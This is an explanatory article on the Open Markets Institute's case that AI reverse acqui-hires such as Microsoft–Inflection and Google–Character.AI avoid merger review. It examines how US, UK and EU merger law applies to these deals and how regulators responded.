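# Barry Lynn and the Open Markets Institute on AI acqui-hires such as Microsoft–Inflection

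## The deals and the merger rules they raise

Since March 2024, Microsoft, Google and other large technology firms have hired the leaders and key staff of AI startups and paid to license the startups' technology, without buying the companies. The Open Markets Institute, an American antimonopoly group, argues that these deals are mergers arranged to avoid merger review. In a merger review, a competition authority can clear a merger, attach conditions or seek to stop it. Microsoft and Google reply that they hired people and licensed technology, and that the startups remain independent.

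Barry Lynn, executive director of the Open Markets Institute, is a former foreign correspondent and magazine editor who has written three books, from *End of the Line* (2005) to *Liberty from All Masters* (2020), according to the institute's staff biography, *Barry Lynn*. His team began as a programme at New America, a think tank that had received millions of dollars from Google and from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. New America dismissed Lynn in 2017, reportedly after his antitrust views displeased its big donors. *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader* (Hackett, 2017) reported that New America disputed that account. The institute became independent that September. It publishes research and journalism, sends comments and petitions to regulators, and files court briefs, with a particular interest in online platforms.

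### How a reverse acqui-hire works

In an ordinary acqui-hire, a firm buys a whole company mainly for its staff. Fridman points out in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a 2026 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, that US law treats such a purchase like any other, because a buyer's motive has no bearing on its duty to notify the authorities. In a reverse acqui-hire, a large firm hires a startup's leaders and key staff and pays to license its technology, but does not buy the company. The term was in the business press by July 2024, when Meyer (2024) applied it to Microsoft's deal with the chatbot company Inflection in *Big AI's 'reverse acqui-hire' deals get more scrutiny*.

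The large firm first offers jobs to the startup's founders and the employees it wants, who resign and join it. It also pays the startup for a licence to its AI models and related technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can still use the technology and license it to others. The startup may also agree, for a further sum, not to sue over the loss of its staff. The startup then passes much of the money to its investors, appoints new managers and carries on with the remaining staff, sometimes in a different line of business.

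An employer normally owes nothing to the old employer of the people it recruits, but in these deals the old employer can receive hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Legal risk explains part of the payment, since engineers who leave together and build similar products elsewhere can prompt lawsuits over intellectual property. Microsoft gave this reason for its licence from Inflection, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Fridman adopts a harsher reading from the law scholars Brian Broughman, Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein, who regard the licence fee as really a way to pay off the startup's venture capitalists. Both explanations can be true, because the same payment can protect against lawsuits and secure the investors' consent.

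The structure also changes who gets the money. In a purchase, the price goes to the shareholders, including employees with shares, in the order set by the shares' terms. A reverse acqui-hire has no purchase price. The staff who move negotiate new pay with their new employer, and the investors receive what the startup distributes from the fee. Employees who stay hold shares in a company that has just lost its leaders, and Fridman writes that this equity often ends up worthless. This depends on the terms, though, and the staff who stayed at Character.AI did better.

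### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the AI researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company trained its own large language models. In May 2023 it released Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted as a friendly companion with emotional as well as general intelligence. Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, in a mix of cash and cloud-computing credit, at a valuation of $4 billion. Microsoft had also given Inflection a line of credit, and Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies.

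On 19 March 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that Suleyman would head a new division, Microsoft AI, which would run the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. Simonyan would be its chief scientist. Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, added that "several members" of the Inflection team had chosen to come too. Press reports the same week put the number much higher, at most of Inflection's 70 or so employees, and the Competition and Markets Authority later said it was almost all of the team. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, a paper on the competition law of these deals, counts only two employees who stayed.

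Neither company announced a price. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*, broke the news of the payment, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* divided it into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the mass hiring. These figures come from unnamed people familiar with the deal. The Competition and Markets Authority blacked out the sums in its published decision, but the decision does confirm the parts of the arrangement:

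- Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's employees.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
- Inflection and its shareholders, in return for a separate payment, gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. A press report that the technology commentator Siegler quotes put the renegotiated line at $140 million.
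- Microsoft agreed to lend a team of the former Inflection employees back to Inflection for a transition period, to give engineering and technical support.

Inflection used the licence fee to pay its investors. The source for Hu and Varghese said that Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors would get back 1.5 times what they had put in, while Haekens gives a range of 1.1 to 1.5 times. At the higher rate, $650 million repays about $433 million of investment, a third of what Inflection had raised in June 2023 alone. The fee alone cannot have paid every investor on those terms, though part of that funding round had come as cloud credit rather than cash. Bloomberg (2024) reported on the day of the announcement that the investors also kept their shares, and with them a claim on any later earnings. They would have had to give up those shares if Microsoft had bought the whole company. The return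 was still modest for investors in a company valued at $4 billion nine months earlier.

Inflection kept its technology and its name. Its new chief executive, Sean White, had led research and development at Mozilla, and Hoffman stayed on the board. In *The new Inflection* (2024), the company said it would focus on what it called its AI studio, which would build and adapt models for business customers. It would offer its latest model through Microsoft's Azure cloud and later through other clouds. Pi would continue with no immediate changes. With far fewer staff and less need to train models, Inflection also tried to shed computing capacity and sought a partial refund from its supplier CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg.

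The two sides gave different reasons for choosing this form over a sale. Suleyman told Bloomberg that Inflection had not found an effective business model. Microsoft told the Competition and Markets Authority that buying the company outright was not an option, because it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot or Pi's users and trademark. The CMA thought that Microsoft's internal documents supported this account "to an extent", but that some of them pointed to further motives, which the published decision leaves out.

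### Google, Character.AI and the later deals

Google's deal with Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate real and fictional characters, followed on 2 August 2024. The startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google. Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* that Google took a non-exclusive licence to the startup's language models and that Character.AI's general counsel became interim chief executive. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion.

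Far fewer people moved from Character.AI to Google than from Inflection to Microsoft. Haekens puts the number who left at 30 out of 130, and The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* also reports that most of the team stayed to work on the product. The deal provided for a buyout of investors' shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion, according to Sisco (2025), in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*. Its earlier valuation was $1 billion. The remaining employees received one-time cash payments and shares in the restructured company. Google said that it held no stake and that Character.AI remained separate. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

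Other firms structured deals in the same way. Amazon hired the founders and about two-thirds of the staff of Adept, another AI startup, in June 2024. In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, and to hire its leaders, after OpenAI failed to buy the company. Nvidia made a similar deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. Meta's deal with Scale AI in June 2025 was different because Meta bought a 49% stake for about $14 billion, in addition to hiring the chief executive and some of the technical staff.

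### The rules in the United States

American law separates the duty to report an acquisition from the question of whether it is lawful. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires the parties to a large acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before closing. Congress passed it because separating two companies after they have combined is much harder than keeping them apart. The Act covers acquisitions of voting securities (chiefly shares that carry a vote for directors), assets, and non-corporate interests, which are stakes in businesses such as partnerships and limited liability companies.

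The Act applies only to acquisitions above a minimum value, which was $119.5 million in 2024 and $126.4 million in 2025. It has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An acquisition worth more than $535.5 million now requires notification whatever the size of the parties, unless an exemption applies. Between those two figures, whether the parties must notify also depends on their sales and assets. The value of an asset acquisition is the higher of its price and its fair market value. After notifying, the parties must normally wait 30 days before closing, and the agencies can extend the wait by demanding more information.

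The FTC's rules also allow the agencies to judge a deal by its substance when the parties structured it to avoid notification. The agencies have seldom used this power. Fridman gives the example of Canon's purchase of a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba sold all of the subsidiary's voting shares for $900, with a specially created company as their nominal holder, and at the same time sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in 2019 to settle the government's case.

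Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that are likely to lessen competition substantially or that tend to create a monopoly. The original 1914 text covered only share purchases, and Congress extended it to asset purchases in 1950 after companies had found ways around it. Section 7 applies to acquisitions of any value, and the agencies can challenge a deal that nobody had to report, even after it has closed. They must then prove in court that the deal is likely to harm competition.

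### The rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Companies in the UK have no general duty to notify a merger. CMA staff look for deals that merit investigation, and the CMA can open a case on its own initiative. It must first establish a relevant merger situation, the legal term for a deal it can review. Two "enterprises" must cease to be distinct by coming under common ownership or control, and the deal must pass a test based on either UK turnover or the parties' share of supply of some product or service. For a completed merger, the CMA has four months to refer the case for an in-depth investigation, starting from completion or from when the main facts became public, whichever is later.

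Both halves of the first requirement are broad. An enterprise means all or part of the activities of a business, and need not be a company. Under guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a group of employees can be enough if their know-how allows a particular business activity to continue, but a collection of "bare assets" is unlikely to qualify. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that control begins at "material influence" over a business, well short of majority ownership. Jurisdiction only allows the CMA to investigate. To act against a merger, it must also find a substantial lessening of competition.

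The EU Merger Regulation applies to a concentration, which is a lasting change of control over all or part of a business. Under the regulation, control can pass through the purchase of shares or assets, by contract or "by any other means". But Haekens notes that a purchase of assets qualifies only if the assets amount to a business, or part of one, with a market presence and turnover of its own. The European Commission has jurisdiction over a concentration if the turnover of the companies involved exceeds set thresholds, in which case they must notify it and wait for clearance before completing the deal.

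## Open Markets' case against the deals

The fullest statement of the case against the Inflection deal comes from a coalition that included the Open Markets Institute. In April 2024 the CMA invited comments on Microsoft's AI deals with Inflection and the French developer Mistral, and on Amazon's with the American developer Anthropic. Six civil society groups responded in May with a joint submission, which Article 19 published as *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). The signatories were the Open Markets Institute, Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, the legal campaign group Foxglove, ICCL Enforce (part of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties), Rebalance Now and Clean Up the Internet. A seventh group, the Balanced Economy Project, supported the submission.

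Only the Inflection deal was a reverse acqui-hire. Microsoft put €15 million into Mistral and Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic, and both startups kept developing models with their own staff. The coalition nevertheless saw all three deals as part of one strategy by large technology firms to bring AI startups under their control before the startups can threaten them.

### The argument

Applied to Inflection, the argument has four steps:

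1. A dominant firm wants a startup's people and technology.
2. Buying the startup would attract merger review, so the firm hires the people and licenses the technology instead.
3. The startup loses its core staff and stops competing with the dominant firm.
4. Competition suffers as it would after a merger, but no authority has reviewed the deal.

The coalition cited emails disclosed in the US government's search monopoly case against Google to show that Microsoft needed outside help. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted "to do this", which the coalition took to mean investing in OpenAI. The emails are good evidence that Microsoft looked outside for AI capability it lacked, but they concern a different startup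 and predate the Inflection deal by almost five years.

Two of the institute's staff, Von Thun and Hanley (2024), later argued in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* that AI specialists are so scarce and expensive that smaller firms struggle to recruit or keep them. They cited a UK survey in which 72% of IT managers had trouble finding people for AI work, and an April 2024 count of 501 generative AI vacancies at Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple. Those figures cover AI jobs in general, not the much smaller group of people who can build a leading model.

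The coalition relied on other people's reading of the deal to support its claim that firms choose this form to avoid scrutiny. It quoted a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, who called the Inflection deal the new way for the largest technology companies to make acquisitions: "You get the IP and team without FTC scrutiny or approval." The coalition disclosed in a footnote that Menlo has a stake in Anthropic. It also quoted Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, who had said that such deals were escaping the usual checks. These remarks show that informed observers saw a gap in merger review, but they are not evidence of what Microsoft intended.

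If the deal had the effects of a merger, there is a case for reviewing it whatever Microsoft intended. In the institute's newsletter, Sander McComiskey called the result "by almost any standard, a de facto acquisition" (McComiskey (2024), in *The Corner Newsletter*). Fridman (2026) likewise finds the competitive effect nearly identical to that of a traditional acquisition, because Microsoft took over Inflection's old mission while Inflection's new managers changed the company's direction.

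### The evidence on Inflection

Most of the facts in the submission are well documented. The CMA later confirmed the loss of staff, the licence and the waiver of legal claims, but the sums the coalition gave come from press reports. The coalition also mentioned "hints" that the deal was really worth more than $1 billion, without giving a source.

The waiver is useful evidence for the coalition because the payment for it indicates that the two companies negotiated the staff's departure as part of a wider transaction. That makes it harder to describe the move as a series of individual career decisions.

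The coalition wrote that what remained of Inflection was "giving up on its own chatbot", Pi, which went further than the facts then allowed. Inflection had announced that Pi would continue with no immediate changes. It did shift towards business customers, 12 days after launching Inflection-2.5, a model that the coalition described as a direct competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The coalition also doubted that anyone would hear from Inflection again, but in May 2024 both this and the end of Pi were still predictions.

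The coalition's boldest inference was that the deal "almost certainly influenced" Inflection's move away from developing models. It expected internal documents to confirm this but cited none. The claim is easy to accept if it means only that a company would struggle to keep building models after losing nearly everyone who built them. The timing fits that reading, since Inflection announced its new business on the same day Microsoft announced the hiring.

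The idea that Microsoft steered Inflection out of the market has much less support. The coalition noted that Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards and suggested that this "may have helped" Microsoft influence Inflection, but it gave no example of Hoffman helping in this way. Inflection also had its own reasons to change course. Suleyman had said that it lacked an effective business model, and even McComiskey called it a "flagging startup".

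The coalition also saw "good reasons" to treat the deal as a killer acquisition, a purchase that ends a potential rival's product or development. That description fits what happened to Inflection as an independent developer better than what happened to the team's work. According to the coalition, the former employees were now building OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. But the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* records that the deal enabled them to continue Inflection's plans for consumer AI products inside Microsoft. This finding supports the coalition's argument that Microsoft acquired part of Inflection's business, but makes it harder to argue that Microsoft ended the work.

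### What the coalition asked the CMA to do

The coalition asked for a Phase 1 inquiry, the CMA's initial formal investigation, into each of the three deals. It wanted the CMA to consider whether the large firms had gained material influence over the startups and whether the deals would lead to a substantial lessening of competition. It also asked whether they were anti-competitive agreements under the Competition Act 1998, which can apply where there is no merger. The coalition then listed more specific matters to examine:

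- whether the startups could still compete freely for customers, including against Microsoft and Amazon;
- whether Microsoft or Amazon was steering the startups' research, for example away from open-source models or away from developing models altogether;
- whether either side had privileged access to the other's technology;
- whether the licences were exclusive, in their terms or in practice;
- whether the startups would find it harder to supply other firms, and whether Microsoft and Amazon would have reason to withhold inputs from the startups' rivals;
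- whether the deals had slowed or stopped innovation at the startup or at the large firm;
- whether the deals, taken together, were creating oligopolies across the AI industry.

Much of this list applies to a startup that still has its staff and depends on a large investor, as Anthropic and Mistral did. For Inflection, the relevant concerns were the change in its research and the loss of its products.

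The coalition wanted the CMA to investigate the deals and unwind any it found anti-competitive. Undoing an investment can mean selling the shares, but the coalition did not explain how the CMA could undo the Inflection deal. An authority might be able to cancel a licence, but it cannot make engineers who have already taken new jobs return to their former employer.

The coalition got the inquiry it wanted into Inflection. The CMA opened the case on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

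The coalition thought policing individual deals would probably not be enough. It also proposed forced licensing, rules requiring dominant firms to supply others on fair and equal terms, and "full corporate quarantines", which would keep a dominant firm out of a line of business. Its British model was Openreach, the network arm of the telecoms company BT. Under a settlement with the regulator Ofcom, BT formally separated Openreach from its retail business, and Openreach had to offer rival broadband providers the same terms it gave the rest of BT.

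These wider proposals address a problem that a ban on hiring deals would not solve. Von Thun and Hanley write that the cost of training and running large models makes it almost impossible for an independent AI startup to survive without an outside sponsor, often one of the large cloud companies. If they are right, blocking the Microsoft deal would have kept Inflection in the market only if the startup could also get affordable computing power from a supplier with no interest in absorbing it.

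### The AT&T precedent

The coalition's main historical example is the US government's 1956 settlement with AT&T. AT&T was then the largest private company in the world, with some 598,000 employees and a monopoly over US telephone networks and their equipment. Its laboratory, Bell Labs, had developed the transistor, but in the coalition's account AT&T increased production slowly to protect its other businesses. The Justice Department had sued to break the company up. The settlement, a consent decree with the force of a court order, left AT&T whole but kept it out of computing. It also required AT&T to let other companies use more than 7,000 of its US patents without paying royalties.

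The coalition credits the decree with starting the computer age. It cites a 2017 paper by Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, which supports a narrower claim. The economists compared the fields in which AT&T had to license its patents with technologically similar fields in which it did not. Over the first five years, patenting rose by 25% in the fields with compulsory licences, relative to the others. Small and new companies outside the telecommunications industry drove the increase.

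The coalition used this history to answer the objection that strong antitrust action would harm the AI market. It is a good answer, but it has much less bearing on hiring deals. The decree dealt with an established monopoly, not a merger or the recruitment of a rival's staff. It also worked by spreading patents, which many companies can use at once, whereas an engineer usually works for one employer. Other firms could still seek a licence to Inflection's technology, but they could not get the team that built it.

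The 25% figure also doesn't show that the decree brought competition to AT&T's own industry, since the growth came from companies outside it. The example is more relevant to the coalition's proposals for cloud computing, where a regulator could keep a dominant supplier out of a neighbouring market or make it share its technology.

### What Lynn and the institute's staff have said

Lynn's known statement on AI deals predates the Inflection hiring. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency asked the large firms for documents on how the partnerships affected business decisions and competition for the inputs AI developers need.

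Lynn welcomed the FTC's inquiry in the Open Markets Institute's press release *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships*. He said that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already in a position to dominate AI "up and down the tech stack", and that the best way to avoid threats to democracy and economic wellbeing was to "strike at the root". The release also cited the institute's November 2023 report, which called on American and European authorities to separate the platforms from ownership of AI technologies.

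This statement is about the power of large firms, not hiring. The FTC's inquiry did not deal with hiring either, and the staff report that ended it in January 2025 covered the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, not acqui-hires. The FTC looked at Inflection in a separate investigation, which Redmond Channel Partner (2024) reported in June of that year. McComiskey's newsletter article names the Justice Department as the investigator in one passage and the FTC in another; the FTC is correct.

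Lynn has no known public statement on Inflection, Character.AI or Groq, so there is little record of his own views on reverse acqui-hires. His colleagues have said more, though often in passing. Von Thun and Hanley listed the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals among arrangements that can amount to mergers in practice. They also proposed that authorities consider "mass acquisitions of staff" when deciding whether one firm has gained control or influence over another, which is the institute's most specific proposal on the subject. They said existing laws do not always cover this factor adequately. This was more cautious than the coalition's statement five months earlier that the CMA had "all the powers needed".

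In its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (March 2025), the Open Markets Institute named acqui-hires, killer acquisitions and partnerships as ways in which the largest technology companies undermine innovation. It asked the FTC and the Justice Department to use Section 7 of the Clayton Act to examine mergers and partnerships and, if necessary, block them. The submission did not discuss how Section 7 would apply to a deal made up of job offers and a licence.

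Nvidia's deal with Groq drew a more concrete complaint about competition. FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, wrote that Nvidia had about 85% of the AI chip market and that the few alternatives were disappearing. In a $20 billion deal, Nvidia had gained rights to Groq's chip designs and hired its top executives, including Jonathan Ross, one of the original designers of Google's AI chip. Groq is in one respect a better example for the institute than Inflection, because Nvidia already dominated the market Groq was trying to compete in. FitzGerald did not discuss whether the deal had avoided merger review.

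The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued jointly with the Justice Department in March, asked the public how well merger reporting requirements work in general. Neither Lynn nor the institute is known to have responded.

### Objections to deals that regulators reviewed

The institute also objects to mergers that authorities review and approve. In December 2024 it joined eight other groups in opposing Nvidia's planned purchase of Run:ai, a startup whose software manages computing workloads. This was an ordinary acquisition that the European Commission was already reviewing. *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* warned that Nvidia could tie the software to its own chips or deny it to competing suppliers such as AMD and Intel. It urged the Commission not to rely on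 Nvidia's announcement that Run:ai's services would remain open source.

The European Commission approved NVIDIA's purchase without conditions. In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, the Open Markets Institute said it deeply regretted the decision and called for in-depth investigations that could end in structural remedies or prohibition. In January 2026 it made a similar request about Google's purchase of the cloud security company Wiz.

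In *European Merger Guidelines*, the Open Markets Institute also asked the European Commission to presume that acquisitions by dominant firms are illegal, and to consider banning acquisitions by "super-dominant" ones. It later welcomed the Commission's draft guidelines, but in *‘Magic Words’ Risk Undermining Significant Progress in Merger Review Guidelines* it warned against accepting large firms' claims about scale and efficiency too readily.

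Classifying a reverse acqui-hire as a merger would matter much more under a presumption of illegality, because a dominant firm would have to justify any deal classified that way. Under current UK law, the CMA would still have to find that the deal harmed competition.

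## Do the deals escape merger review?

Whether reverse acqui-hires escape merger review depends on whether the law treats them as mergers, whether the companies must notify authorities in advance, and whether an authority can still act without being notified. The answers for the Inflection deal varied by country. British, European and German authorities all called it a merger. In the United States, where Microsoft filed nothing, no agency has publicly decided whether it was one.

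### What the agencies can do without a filing

American defenders of the deals argue that a missing notification changes little. The FTC and the Justice Department can investigate any acquisition under Section 7, and they can sue after it has closed. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, a February 2026 article in the newsletter Competition on the Merits, makes this case at length. The article expresses certainty that the agencies had teams reviewing the Inflection, Character.AI and Groq deals. It offers no evidence, but press reports describe an investigation into each deal.

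The author's main example of a late challenge is less convincing. The FTC sued Meta years after clearing its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which shows that an agency can challenge a completed deal. But the FTC brought a monopolisation case rather than a Section 7 case, and lost it in November 2025.

Advance notice gives the agencies information about a deal and a waiting period in which they can ask a court to block it while the two companies are still separate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). If the agencies demand more information, the wait normally runs until 30 days after the companies have complied. The agencies can also sue after a merger is completed, but without these advantages, and such challenges are rare.

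Agencies open no investigation and make no further request in 92% of reported deals, so a missing filing matters mainly for the few deals that an agency would have wanted to examine closely. Microsoft's hiring of almost all of an AI laboratory's staff would very likely have been one of them.

Competition on the Merits concedes much of this. A large firm that closes a deal without filing gains speed, certainty and an advantage in court, though this falls well short of immunity. Section 7 lets the agencies argue from likely future harm, but judges reviewing a completed deal tend to want evidence of harm that has already happened. The author calls this a change in the "de facto standard of review".

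The article also suggests that an agency could get an emergency court order before a reverse acqui-hire closes, but the agencies had no time to do so with Inflection, because the deal took effect the day Microsoft announced it. The article suggests that these deals are easier to undo than ordinary mergers because they involve no physical assets. Undoing the Inflection deal would be no easier, though, since no court could order the engineers to return.

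### The CMA's ruling on Inflection

Companies generally do not have to notify the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of mergers, so the form of the deal could help Microsoft avoid review only if it put the deal outside the CMA's jurisdiction. Microsoft argued that the CMA lacked jurisdiction. The dispute was over whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", meaning at least part of the activities of Inflection's business, or only "bare assets".

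The CMA took its test from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a defunct ferry operator whose ships Eurotunnel had bought. An authority must ask whether the buyer got more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment on the open market. If so, it must ask whether the extra value came from the old business having already used those assets together.

Microsoft had several objections:

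- The employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers. No offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.
- The licence only protected the new recruits from lawsuits when they used what they knew.
- Inflection still owned Pi and all its intellectual property, and could license them to anyone.
- Inflection's consumer and business products depended on each other, and Microsoft had not continued that combined business. The former Inflection staff were working on Copilot.

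The Competition and Markets Authority answered that the economic result mattered more than the sequence of contracts. Microsoft's job offers were conditional on the waiver of legal claims, which tied the hiring to the rest of the deal. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so the people who develop a model are the core of the business, and intellectual property loses its value without them. Microsoft had acquired a team that had shared know-how, existing projects and settled ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products at once. Inflection had to borrow back some of its former employees to help their replacements.

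The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have been enough on their own to count as an enterprise, and that the licence strengthened the case. Microsoft had also gained access to computing clusters, but the CMA did not need to rely on that. The finding about the team is especially important for later deals, because a large firm could not avoid UK review simply by leaving out the licence.

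The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used the share-of-supply test, which requires the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the merger to increase that share. The CMA applied the test to chatbots and measured share by visits to their websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70%, and Inflection's own share was no more than 5%.

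The CMA reached that figure partly by counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the ground that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it material influence over OpenAI. It also counted Pi's visitors as part of what Microsoft had acquired, although Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. Microsoft objected that employees have no market share of their own. The CMA replied that the same enterprise had supplied Pi before the deal and was now developing Copilot. This reasoning follows from the CMA's finding on the team, but it makes the size test fairly easy to meet whenever a dominant firm hires the makers of a competing product.

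The ruling has limits as a precedent. At this first stage the CMA needed only to believe that it "is or may be the case" that a relevant merger situation existed, and no court reviewed its reasoning. The CMA also decided five and a half months after the staff had moved, partly because Microsoft and Inflection failed to answer information requests on time, which stopped the statutory clock for about a month. Still, the CMA did review the deal, and cleared it because it found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition.

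### The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands

The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, or in EU terms a concentration. Fridman quotes its reasons, which were that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and that Inflection had announced a move into a different business. But Inflection's turnover was far below the EU thresholds, so the Commission could act only if national authorities referred the case. Seven member states had asked it to review the deal.

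On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice removed the basis for those requests. In a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company, the court held that the Commission cannot accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal under its own law. All seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter on 18 September. The Commission therefore stated its view that the deal was a concentration only in an announcement, and never issued a formal decision that Microsoft could have challenged.

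Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reached a similar result in November 2024. It found that taking over all the employees, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, amounted to a merger. German law allows review of some high-value deals even if the target has little turnover, but the target must have substantial operations in Germany, which Inflection did not have.

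These outcomes only partly support Open Markets. The deal did escape review by the Commission and the Bundeskartellamt, but because Inflection's turnover and German operations were too small, which would have been just as true if Microsoft had bought every share. Startups that are valuable before they earn much money can fall outside merger review in Europe, and this would remain the case even if every authority treated mass hiring as a merger.

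National powers to call in smaller deals would address that gap more directly. Italy has such a power and used it to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai to the Commission. The Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets has asked for one. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, the departing head of the Commission's competition department reportedly said in August 2025 that it was encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires below the EU thresholds. Since the Illumina judgment, member states can make such referrals only where national law already covers the deal.

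### Does the HSR Act cover the Inflection deal?

The form of the deal mattered much more in the United States. The $650 million price was more than five times the 2024 minimum for notification, and above even the current threshold beyond which the size of the parties is irrelevant. An ordinary purchase at that price would have required a filing unless an exemption applied. Because Microsoft bought no shares or partnership interests, the duty to notify depends on whether hiring the staff and taking a non-exclusive licence counted as acquiring "assets".

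The licence alone is a weak basis for calling the deal a merger. In guidelines from 2017, the agencies said they would analyse an exclusive licence as a merger, including one that was non-exclusive in name but exclusive in practice. Fridman thinks the agencies could argue that Inflection's change of business made Microsoft the real owner of the technology. But Inflection still planned to sell access to its model, and even if the argument succeeded, the parties to the next deal could easily get around it by moving money from the licence fee to the waiver of legal claims.

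Fridman therefore argues that Microsoft acquired Inflection's know-how by hiring its employees. The best evidence is in the agencies' own merger settlements, which often list know-how and business information among the assets a company must sell to preserve competition. A 2019 FTC order involving US Foods defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if a company can sell such knowledge under an order, another company can acquire it. A federal court also held in 1960 that "assets" in Section 7 is a broad term with a practical meaning, not an accounting one.

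The size of the payment supports this reading. According to Fridman, AI licensing deals since 2020 have typically cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year, though those licences were for data, not models. As of 2018, the highest upfront fee for a major biopharmaceutical licence was $240 million. Microsoft paid more than two and a half times that for technology that Inflection could still sell to others. A payment that large is hard to explain as the price of a licence alone, though Microsoft may also have been paying to avoid a lawsuit.

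The other side has good arguments. A company does not own what its employees know in the way it owns a patent, and employees are normally free to leave and use their general skills elsewhere. The settlements describe what a buyer needs to compete, but they don't define when someone must file under the HSR Act. Fridman acknowledges that none of the settlements has listed employees themselves as assets.

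Fridman also relies on a 2015 appeals court decision that let the FTC treat some pharmaceutical patent licences as asset acquisitions even if the licensor kept limited manufacturing rights. Those licences differed considerably from Inflection's because they still transferred exclusive commercial rights. The court also deferred to the FTC's interpretation under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

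If every hire counted as a transfer of assets, ordinary recruitment could require a merger filing. Fridman argues that hiring alone isn't enough, and proposes looking at the money paid, the share of staff who move, and whether the large firm takes over the startup's old work. Inflection fits all three. Character.AI is a harder case because Google paid far more, but most of the staff stayed and kept the product running.

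The FTC's rule against avoidance does not settle the question either. It lets the agencies look past a deal's structure, but the underlying transaction must still be an acquisition that the Act covers. In the Canon–Toshiba case, a company had plainly changed hands through unusual share sales, whereas Inflection's shareholders kept their company.

It is also hard to establish whether firms structure these deals to avoid review. Competition on the Merits argues that most of them would have chosen the same structure even without a filing requirement. Microsoft's statement to the CMA that it did not want Pi or its users somewhat supports this. But the CMA found other motives in Microsoft's documents and did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether avoiding review was one of them.

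Fridman makes a reasonable case that the Act could cover the Inflection deal, but no court has accepted that argument. Practising lawyers take the risk seriously. When a deal would meet the reporting thresholds if an agency treated it as an asset acquisition, WilmerHale advises clients who don't report it to consider recording why.

### What American authorities have done

The FTC acted first, sending subpoenas to Microsoft and Inflection in 2024 to find out whether they had structured their deal to avoid notification. It had published no findings by May 2026, according to Fridman, and no later result is known.

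Sisco reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its deal with Character.AI to avoid merger review. No outcome has become public.

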